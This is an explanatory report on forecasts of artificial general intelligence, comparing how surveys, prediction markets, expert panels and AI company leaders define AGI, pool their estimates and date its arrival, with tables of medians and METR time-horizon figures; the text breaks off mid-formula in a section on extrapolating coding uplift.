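# Forecasts of artificial general intelligence within about a decade, and their use in policy planning

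## What counts as general AI, and what a forecast of it says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all intellectual work. There is no agreed test for it. Researchers, company leaders and professional forecasters publish estimates of when it might arrive, which range from the next few years to well into the next century. The estimates differ partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they use the term AGI for different things. Readers add to the confusion when they quote a date from a forecast without its probability.

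Forecasts of human-level AI are much older than today's systems. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted it would run on supercomputers by 2010. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted 2029. Both compared computer speeds with the number of operations the brain performs each second, according to the *AI Futures Model* (2025) by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The term AGI was linked to military uses early on. *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, cites a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud on nanotechnology and international security. The paper described AI "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. Surveys of experts came later. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median estimate of even odds of human-level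 AI by about 2040 to 2050, and a nine in ten chance by 2075.

Governments have since become concerned with when AGI might arrive. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point to AI's regular improvement as developers add computing power, unprecedented spending on data centers and chips, and experts' shift toward earlier dates. Companies had already tied commitments to forecasts. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." Holding the company to that promise requires knowing what counts as AGI and what it means to put the odds at better than even.

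### The main definitions

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." The definition does not specify what percentage counts as "most," whether physical work is included, whether cost matters, or whether the comparison is with typical workers or the best ones.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish in AI, uses two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the group's 2023 survey, the median date for full automation was 69 years later than the one for HLMI, even though the two milestones sound nearly identical, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks.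 Different respondents answered the two questions, according to the results summary in *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, so nobody had to reconcile the two dates.

Nobody has a good explanation for the gap. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that respondents may have pictured jobs that people would keep even if machines could do them, such as the priesthood, or may not have thought hard about the question. Sarma and colleagues say that full automation includes economic deployment as well as capability. Respondents may have read the question that way, but its wording concerns only what people could build.

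The name HLMI also has an older definition that is much easier to meet. Müller and Bostrom used it for AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, while the 2023 survey used it for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The two are easy to mix up, and Sarma and colleagues at one point quote the older wording while discussing the 2023 survey's dates.

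Metaculus, a website that pools the predictions of many volunteers, needs a definition that somebody can check. Its best-known AGI question sets four conditions, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, gives in full. One unified system must be able to:

- pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges who are trying to unmask the machine exchange text, images and audio with it;
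- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, or something equivalent, from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- score at least 75% on every subject, and 90% on average, in a large question-and-answer test;
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

The question resolves on a demonstration, a credible statement by the developer that its system could meet all four conditions, or a majority vote of a three-person committee, whichever comes first. 80,000 Hours calls the definition both too strict and too loose. The model car condition could delay resolution for years after AI has taken over most remote office work, because robotics lags. The conditions also don't require work on long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

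The most exact definition of general AI in wide use comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of AI experts and proven forecasters who answer new questions about once a month. As given in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), it requires a commercially available system to outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost no more to run than five times the equivalent human labor.

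Some groups use several thresholds instead of a single definition. Google DeepMind proposed five levels in 2023, from "Emerging" to "Superhuman." The AI Futures Project mostly avoids the term AGI and forecasts narrower milestones, such as top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Other definitions are based on AI's effects, such as economic growth of 10% a year, or "transformative AI," which changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

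### One system, seven verdicts

Suppose a company sells a system that runs in a data center and has no robot body. In every office occupation, it outperforms the 95th-percentile professional on 93% of desk tasks, including projects that last months. It costs three times as much as the people it would replace.

| Definition | Verdict | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LEAP (Forecasting Research Institute) | Pass | It clears the bars for skill, share of tasks and cost |
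| OpenAI charter | Arguable | Depends on whether "most" work includes nursing, building and farming |
| HLMI as Müller and Bostrom used it | Arguable | Depends on whether most professions are desk professions |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | Fail | The 95th percentile is below the top experts |
| Metaculus question (Manifold copy) | Fail | It cannot build the model car |
| HLMI as AI Impacts uses it | Fail | It misses some desk tasks and all physical ones, and costs more than people |
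| Full automation of labor (AI Impacts) | Fail | It does not show that anyone could build a cheaper roofer |

Small changes can alter whether the system counts as AGI. If its running cost doubles, it fails LEAP's test even though it is just as capable. It also fails if the company keeps it for its own use, because LEAP counts only commercial systems. A different machine could chat convincingly for two hours, pass the two written tests and assemble the car, but lose track of any job longer than a day. It would count as AGI on Metaculus but fall far short of LEAP's definition. So a forecast of 2033 and another of 2050 may differ only in how they define AGI.

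### Shown, used, felt

Even people who agree on a definition of AGI can mean different events by its "arrival." Sarma and colleagues distinguish three: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when it is deployed in widely used products and workflows; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. AI researchers usually forecast the first event and economists the last, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be right.

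The length of the gaps is disputed. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Software spreads faster, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch. Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable AI might help deploy itself, and they advise against assuming that the gaps will be as long as they were in the past.

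Some definitions mix the arrival of AGI with later events. The official date on Metaculus would be the day someone publicly describes the system, which could be months after it first worked. LEAP's panelists forecast the year in which more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so the date includes the time experts take to be convinced. HLMI and full automation of labor are defined by what machines can do or what people could build, so either could arrive before anyone loses a job to it.

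This difference affects when a government should act. A system that can help build a weapon is dangerous as soon as it exists, long before most firms have bought it, and it may fall well short of AGI on every definition above. Sarma and colleagues therefore tie safety and security measures to when such a system first exists, while labor and education policy can follow the observed effects on the economy. They also cite 2024 war games in which participants' policy advice varied dramatically with how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

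### Reading the numbers

When a forecaster names a single year, it almost always summarizes a spread of probability over all the years in which the event might happen, plus some chance that it never does. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not. The lower quartile is the year by which the chance reaches 25%, and the upper quartile is the year by which it reaches 75%. Other percentiles work the same way, so the 10th percentile is the year by which the chance reaches 10%. One snapshot of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) put the lower quartile in November 2027, the median in July 2032 and the upper quartile in December 2041, with 1.4% of the probability after 2199. This forecast gives a 50% chance of arrival within the fourteen years between the quartiles, with 25% of the probability on either side.

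The later half of that range is about twice as long as the earlier half. Most AGI forecasts are skewed this way, because AGI can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but could arrive generations later. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project forecast the arrival of the "automated coder," the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland's 10th percentile was mid-2027, the median was five years later, in mid-2032, and the 90th percentile was more than fifty years after that, in 2085.

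The spread is wider still for superintelligence, which the Project defines as AI whose lead over the best humans is twice the best humans' lead over the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. In January 2026 Lifland's 10th and 90th percentiles for it were 2028 and 2165, and those of a colleague, Daniel Kokotajlo, were 2027 and 2195. Both are among the best-known proponents of short timelines, yet each left at least a one-in-ten chance that superintelligence would not exist by 2150. The late tail allows for obstacles such as limits on chips, energy or data, and for the possibility that AI speeds up AI research less than they expect. Even so, their medians that month for AGI, in the sense of TED-AI, were the end of 2030 for Kokotajlo and the start of 2035 for Lifland.

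A late median can hide a large early chance. Suppose a forecaster says in December 2026 that AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2042, sixteen years away. If the chance is the same in every year that AGI has not yet arrived, it must be about 4.2% a year to reach 50% over sixteen years. The chance of arrival within five years is then 1 − (1/2)^(5/16), or about 20%. If a second forecaster has the same median but a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four years, the five-year chance is only about 0.3%. A minister who heard only "50% by 2042" could not tell the two forecasts apart, but the lower quartile would distinguish them. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, for instance, the median for HLMI was 2047, but 80,000 Hours reports that the 25% mark fell in the early 2030s.

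The median is also different from the mode, the single most likely year. When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode usually comes before the median, sometimes by several years. The AI Futures Project published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025. In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers compared the project's old mode with the median of its new estimates and reported that its forecast had moved much later. According to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of 2035. By April 2026 both medians had moved about a year and a half earlier, according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

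The spread in a survey's results can reflect disagreement among respondents, each respondent's own uncertainty, or both. "Half of the respondents gave medians between 2032 and 2037" measures only disagreement, and each respondent might still be unsure by half a century. The AI Impacts survey combines both kinds of spread in its headline curve. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and merge the curves into one, as Adamczewski (2024) describes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Both steps take judgment, as does wording the question, because some respondents name the year for a given probability and others the probability for a given year. Sarma and colleagues estimate that framing shifts the results by ten to fifteen years, even when the definition is held constant.

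Many forecasts, finally, are conditional: they hold only if some stated condition holds. The median LEAP expert in spring 2026 gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Quoted alone, "2050" leaves out the one-in-five chance that it does not happen this century. Multiplying through gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, which puts the unconditional even chance somewhere in the later 2050s. (This is rough, since the median answers to two questions need not come from the same person.)

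The condition can also concern policy. Later in 2026, the AI Futures Project announced in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its dates would from then on assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The group admitted that it had not been clear about this before. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for such slowdowns, while some of the authors had assumed they did not. A reader who expects governments to slow AI development would therefore need to add the expected delay to the Project's dates.

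## When researchers, forecasters and the public expect it

AI Impacts has put nearly the same questions to AI researchers four times since 2016, so its surveys are the best record of how expert opinion has changed. The combined answers gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2061 in the first round and by 2042 in the latest. The HLMI dates and the newest figures in the table below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site. The sample sizes come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, and the older dates for full automation of labor from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues.

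| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation of labor | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(The 2022 date for HLMI is 2059 in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and 2060 in the later journal paper.)

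Between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date hardly moved. The expected wait shrank from 45 years to 37, but mostly because six years had passed. The date then came forward by 17 years in about two and a half years. The biggest drop, in 2023, followed the launch of ChatGPT. It also coincided with a wider sample, as AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two conferences. Grace and colleagues found that the wider sample did not explain the drop, since respondents from the two original conferences gave much the same answers as everyone else.

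For the latest round, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at the six venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 people remained after the organizers removed those they had invited by mistake. The researchers answered in December 2024, but the results only came out in September 2026, so the survey's 2042 date reflects opinions formed before the AI systems of 2025 and 2026.

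### How answers become a date

AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two versions of the question about when HLMI will arrive. It asks half of them how many years it will take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half how likely HLMI is within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both versions.

Asking people for probabilities produces much later dates than asking them for years. In Adamczewski's reanalysis of the raw answers to the 2023 survey, people who supplied years gave a median of 20 years for an even chance of HLMI. Among people who supplied probabilities, the median chance was 30% within 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. After processing, the even-odds dates were 17 and 34 years away, respectively. The published date of 2047, which was 24 years away, blends the two. Nobody has shown why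 the answers differ. One guess is that people who see a list of years running out to 40 assume that 40 years is a reasonable time to wait.

To fit a curve to each person's three points, the analysts use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and can have a long tail of late dates. Two adjustable numbers determine the curve's shape. If the respondent gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for times t₁, t₂ and t₃, and F(t) is the curve's probability of arrival by time t, the analysts choose the curve that minimizes

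(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

A curve with two adjustable numbers can match two points exactly but usually not three, so some of the fits are bad. One person gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. When Adamczewski refitted the answers with curves that pass through all three points, the combined result barely changed.

The choice of method matters more when the analysts combine the curves. AI Impacts averages everyone's probability for each year, and the headline date is the year in which that average reaches 50%. Suppose three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2045 at 95%, 45% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the headline date is 2045. The median is 45%, so using it instead would make the headline date a little later. Averaging the years themselves would not give a useful date, because a few people entered enormous numbers.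 For full automation of labor, the average wait until an even chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years.

Adamczewski found that one group of respondents gave probabilities near zero for full automation by 2080 or 2100, while another gave probabilities near one. The combined date of 2116, which comes from averaging respondents' probabilities, is roughly where the two groups balance and may match hardly anyone's view.

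Adamczewski's own version takes the median across people and gives the two milestones equal weight. Applied to the 2023 survey, it gives a 20% chance of automating all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. Adamczewski has little confidence that the median is a better choice than the average, so 2073 is best read as a second defensible answer alongside the famous 2047, which came from the same survey. Respondents disagreed widely. For 2048, a quarter gave a chance below 1% and another quarter gave one above 60%. The narrow "95% confidence interval" around AI Impacts' published curve measures only how precisely the sample estimates the average, not how much respondents disagreed.

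### Why tasks and occupations are 56 years apart

The gap between the two milestones appears in the raw answers, before any curve is fitted. In 2023, respondents who supplied years typically put an even chance of HLMI 20 years away and of full automation 70 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a median answer of 100 years for full automation in the 2016 survey. Differences between the groups of respondents can't explain the gap, because AI Impacts assigns the questions at random.

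In both questions, AI Impacts told respondents to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." If respondents were thinking of priests and other jobs people would keep anyway, as has been suggested, they would have had to disregard both instructions, which is possible, since people do skim surveys.

Two differences in the questions remain. Only the HLMI question came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. That excludes wars and collapses from the forecast, but it seems unlikely to explain a gap of half a century. The preceding questions are a more promising explanation. Before the question on full automation, respondents had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then think of an occupation that would be among the last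 to be automated and date that too. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they dated full automation. People who got the HLMI question had not gone through these steps, and may have read "every task" and thought of a typical task instead of the hardest one. If so, the later date is the more carefully considered of the two.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that rate of progress gives a median of 19 more years, close to the HLMI answer and far below the 93 years for full automation. But this calculation treats each research area separately, and the last area to reach that level could take far longer than the typical one. Portfolio reports that the organizers could not explain the gap between the HLMI and full automation answers in the 2024 round either.

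Most readers never learn of the gap between the two dates. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Six gave only the earlier (HLMI) date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither.

### Who answers the surveys

A 10% response rate is about what survey researchers expect when they write to 20,000 people, though it looks low. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, describes the precautions for the 2023 round, which had a 15% response rate. The team wrote individually to every author it could reach, paid respondents, and described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" to avoid attracting people with strong views on risk. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, which suggests that activists did not fill the sample but also raises doubts about the quality of the forecasts.

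Most of the biases identified so far make the dates too late. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI significantly sooner than those who took it in North America, but they were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably also underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. It is unclear how much earlier their answers would be. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and found academics more skeptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The sample was small, and the finding concerns explosive growth rather than the date HLMI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues raise a bias in the opposite direction, which is that people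 who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can do.

### A panel that predicts its own verdict

The LEAP survey of April and May 2026 is much more recent. Its experts include AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. A separate group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on political and economic questions, also took part. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), which introduced the project, describes it as an attempt to map the full range of expert and public opinion. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median year was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

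These dates are forecasts of when the panel will agree that AGI exists. Under the Forecasting Research Institute's wording, polling the panel can settle the question, but each forecast is partly about other people. A panelist who expects a system to meet the definition in 2038, and then expects five years of argument about it, should answer 2043. The result also depends on who sits on the panel. The forecasts are very easy to misquote, since "experts expect AGI by 2050" sounds like a forecast about the technology alone.

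A comparison with AI Impacts suggests the wording may matter. LEAP's date is eight years later than 2042, and later still without the condition about 2100. It should be earlier, because LEAP's definition of AGI leaves out physical work and is in most ways easier to meet than HLMI, and the panel answered more than a year later, after a period of fast progress. Something other than the definition must therefore explain the later date. One possible explanation is the time a panel would take to concede that AGI had arrived. Another is that the sample includes economists and policy researchers. The published results do not separate the two.

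### Crowds and superforecasters

Metaculus forecasters expect AGI sooner than any of these groups, even though their four-part definition includes assembling a model car. Their median forecast has also shifted a lot. In 2020 it was about 50 years away. Grace and colleagues give 2039 for 2023 and 2031 for 2025. By late October 2025 the median on the question, which Anthony (2020) wrote, had moved later again, to June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. It was still 2033 in February 2026, according to 80,000 Hours. Around mid-2026, Metaculus showed 8 November 2030. The same page gave September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system, a separate question with an easier test.

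About 1,800 people have forecast on the main question. Anyone can join, so they are probably more interested in AI than the average good forecaster, as 80,000 Hours points out. Within about 18 months, the median moved two years later and then more than two years earlier as forecasters responded to news. Forecasts should change with the news, but these shifts mean that a single median deserves less weight than its precise date suggests.

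Two groups that used roughly the Metaculus definition show most clearly how much the choice of forecasters matters. In 2022, a forecasting tournament collected answers from 33 superforecasters, whose median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023, Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had spent much more time on AI, put the chance at about 28% by 2030. The groups had similar credentials, but their dates for a similar probability were nearly two decades apart. Part of the gap is due to timing, because ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. But Samotsvety's members had also chosen to study AI, and people who do that tend to already think it is important. Samotsvety estimated a 50% chance of AGI by the early 2040s; Grace and colleagues cite the date as 2043.

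The superforecasters on the LEAP panel now give a median of 2047. The 2022 group gave only a one-in-four chance by around that year. The comparison is loose because the people and definitions differ, but the most likely explanation is that superforecasters, a traditionally cautious group, have moved their forecasts much earlier.

### Researchers who say it is already here

The news site Cybernews ran the most recent and smallest poll of researchers, questioning 103 people online between 1 and 9 October 2026. All had published or contributed to papers on AI, including papers that were not peer reviewed. According to *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a report on the Romanian technology site Playtech, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

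In total, 46.6% of respondents answered two years or less, and 66% answered five years or less. The median respondent therefore expects AGI between late 2029 and late 2031.

Much of that comes from the definition. Cybernews described AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not originally trained for. It set no minimum share of tasks, no limit on cost and no requirement to manage long projects. A researcher could reasonably say that today's best models meet this definition but fail LEAP's test by a wide margin.

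The small sample is another problem. With 103 respondents, chance alone could move the 22.3% by about eight percentage points in either direction, even if they were a random sample of researchers. Some of their answers are also hard to reconcile. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that reaching AGI will take a fundamental breakthrough, and the totals imply that at least 19 of them also said that AGI exists already or will exist within five years. They may expect the breakthrough soon, or they may have answered quickly.

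If about a fifth of the researchers polled say that AGI exists while most of the others disagree, then the share of experts who say so will rise over a period of years rather than all at once. LEAP's date marks the point where that share passes one half.

### What the public expects

The best recent evidence on the public also comes from LEAP, which asks a sample of ordinary Americans many of the same questions as its experts. It gives a date for a simpler milestone than AGI, but not for AGI itself. METR measures AI systems by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that a system completes at a stated success rate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. The median superforecaster answered 2028, the median expert 2030, and the median member of the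 public 2037.

Most people have never had a reason to think about this technical question, but the public also tends to expect less progress than experts do on more familiar subjects. Portfolio reports that this happened 71% of the time across LEAP's forecasts. For example, experts thought generative AI might assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%.

The public's expectations have also barely changed. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, the panel rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the public's average rose by 0.07 points, to 7.25. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39, to 7.89, and the experts' by 0.20, to 8.06. These figures suggest that the public, on average, expects AI to be about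 as important as a very successful consumer technology.

### Which groups expect AGI within 10 to 15 years

Ten years from 2026 is 2036, and fifteen years is 2041. The table shows each group's latest estimate without adjusting for differences in how the groups defined artificial general intelligence.

| Group and date of forecast | 50% chance by | Within 10 years? | Within 15 years? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
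| Cybernews poll of researchers, October 2026 | 2029–2031 (middle respondent) | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus, mid-2026 | November 2030 | Yes | Yes |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | Early 2040s | No | Borderline |
| AI Impacts, HLMI, December 2024 | 2042 | No | No, by one year |
| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | 2047, if before 2100 | No | No |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 | No | No |
| AI Impacts, full automation of labor, December 2024 | 2098 | No | No |

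The two early medians come from a small poll with a loose definition and a website with self-selected forecasters. The larger and more carefully drawn samples give later medians, though the HLMI date misses the fifteen-year mark by so little that an update for 2025 and 2026 could easily bring it inside. A group with a "No" in the last column may still think early arrival likely enough to matter. Drawing a straight line between the LEAP experts' 25% and 50% years, and allowing for the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century, gives roughly a 24% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2041.

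Some comparisons in this section change one factor and hold most others constant, so they give a rough idea of why forecasts differ.

| What differs | What stays the same | Difference in dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording: respondents supply probabilities instead of years (HLMI, 2023) | Definition, population, year | 17 years |
| Wording, and perhaps definition: occupations instead of tasks (AI Impacts, 2024) | Population, year, method of pooling | 56 years |
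| Definition: general instead of "weakly general" AI (Metaculus, 2026) | Website, date | 3 years |
| Sample: LEAP experts instead of LEAP superforecasters (2026) | Question, date | 3 years |
| Sample: the 2022 superforecasters instead of Samotsvety | Roughly the definition, but not the year | About 19 years, at the 25% mark |
| Year of the survey: 2022 instead of 2023 (HLMI) | Question, type of respondent | 12 years |

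The differences overlap, so they can't be added up. Swapping the blanks in a question changes the forecast by 17 years, more than the 12 years by which the field's opinion moved in ChatGPT's first year. The difference between forecasts for tasks and occupations is larger than the difference between Metaculus and the LEAP experts. Definitions probably matter more than the three years in the table suggest, because the Metaculus pair compares two fairly similar tests, and no one has yet given the same people both the Cybernews and LEAP definitions.

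## The case for arrival within about five years

Several people who build or closely follow the most advanced AI expect AGI before the end of 2031, sooner than the large surveys suggest. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in May 2026 it would arrive by 2029 or 2030, according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. In February, Sam Altman of OpenAI said AI could reach superintelligence within two years. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to be "better than humans at almost everything" not much later than 2027.

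These dates have stayed roughly the same. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* (2025) that by April 2025 all three leaders had predicted AGI within five years, and Amodei had already named 2027 that January. This stability counts a little in the forecasts' favor, since a predicted date that moves back a year every year is a sign of wishful thinking.

These dates are hard to check because none comes with a probability or a test. In September 2026, OpenAI's Greg Brockman said that one could already speak of AGI with the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, but he also called the concept fuzzy, as Ballerano (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?* Anthropic was more specific, predicting "powerful AI" by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research gave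 the company some credit for making a prediction at all, then defined the term more precisely and put the chance of reaching it by then at about 6%.

Company leaders may be biased toward early dates because they need to raise money and would not have reached their position without believing in AI. 80,000 Hours still gives their forecasts some weight, because they see the next generation of models before anyone else and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, though too optimistic. It guesses that AGI will take longer than they predict, perhaps by only a few years.

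The AI Futures Project has published the most detailed case for early arrival. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. At that point, roughly, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers with no AI. The update also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI, the Project's milestone for matching top experts, will arrive before 2028. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction but worries in *Quickly, There's No Time* that some people are overreacting. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

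### The argument

The case starts with two inputs to AI training, computing power and algorithms, which have both improved roughly exponentially. Forecasters combine them into "effective compute," the computing power a developer would need to reach the same ability with a fixed set of methods. In its August model, the AI Futures Project assumes that every tenfold increase in training compute adds the same number of points to an AI model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which merges many tests into one scale. The project put the top score at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

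AI's measured ability has kept pace with the inputs. The length of software task that AI can complete has doubled with roughly every five-point rise in ECI, as the writer Ramez Naam explains in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 15 points a year, that is a doubling every four months. If this continues, before the end of the decade AI will go from tasks that take a person hours to projects that take a person a year.

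People who expect early arrival also argue that no known obstacle will stop the trend before AGI arrives. METR studied Anthropic's internal research for 11 weeks and found no sign of significant bottlenecks to further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR also found that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Those who expect early arrival therefore think that assuming a steady trend may be too cautious, and that anyone who expects a much later date should name the obstacle.

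The weakest step in the argument is from AI that can complete long software projects to AI that can do nearly all intellectual work. The AI Futures Project argues that software is the first thing AI needs to master, because AI that can write the code and choose the experiments for AI research will then work out how to do other intellectual work.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's chart of time horizons is probably the most cited evidence for early AGI. METR is a nonprofit with about 30 staff in Berkeley, California. Private philanthropies provide most of its funding, and the big AI companies give it free computing credits but no money, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*

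METR created the measure because models go from failing an ordinary test to acing it within a year or two, and because scores on different tests can't be compared. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest set has 66 single steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds, and the hardest has research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours. METR times human experts on the tasks to give each one a length in human time, then gives the same tasks to an AI model and records how often it succeeds.

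Success becomes rarer as tasks get longer. METR fits a logistic curve, which falls smoothly from near 100% to near zero, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. One way to write such a curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^k)

where t is the task's length in human time, H is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls. When t equals H, the fraction is one half. The time horizon has nothing to do with how long the AI itself works, which is usually much less.

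The first five figures below come from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), and the last comes from Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
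| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours |

The doubling time has shortened. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. In April 2026 Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project estimated four months, and Lifland four and a half. The table shows a similar rate, with seven and a half doublings in 35 months (from 4 minutes to 12 hours), or one every 4.7 months.

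According to Naam, Mythos Preview's 80% time horizon was 4 hours. If expert-level work means completing a year-long project (2,000 working hours) 80% of the time, the horizon must double nine times to reach that level. If each doubling takes four months, AI would get there in spring 2029. At the old rate of 210 days per doubling, it would get there in mid-2031, still within about five years.

METR can no longer measure the best models well, however. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit. The top of that range is 13 times the bottom, a gap equal to more than a year of progress at the current pace. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real. Ballerano notes that by September, METR's tests gave no reliable figure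 above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's November update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

### Extrapolating uplift

The AI Futures Project now prefers a different measure, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 2x means that engineers work twice as fast. In August 2026 the Project published a simple model that predicts when the automated coder will arrive, meaning an AI that a company would choose over its human engineers.

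The model assumes that uplift minus 1, the part of the speed that AI adds, doubles at a steady rate. The wait is then

months to go = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (today's uplift − 1)]

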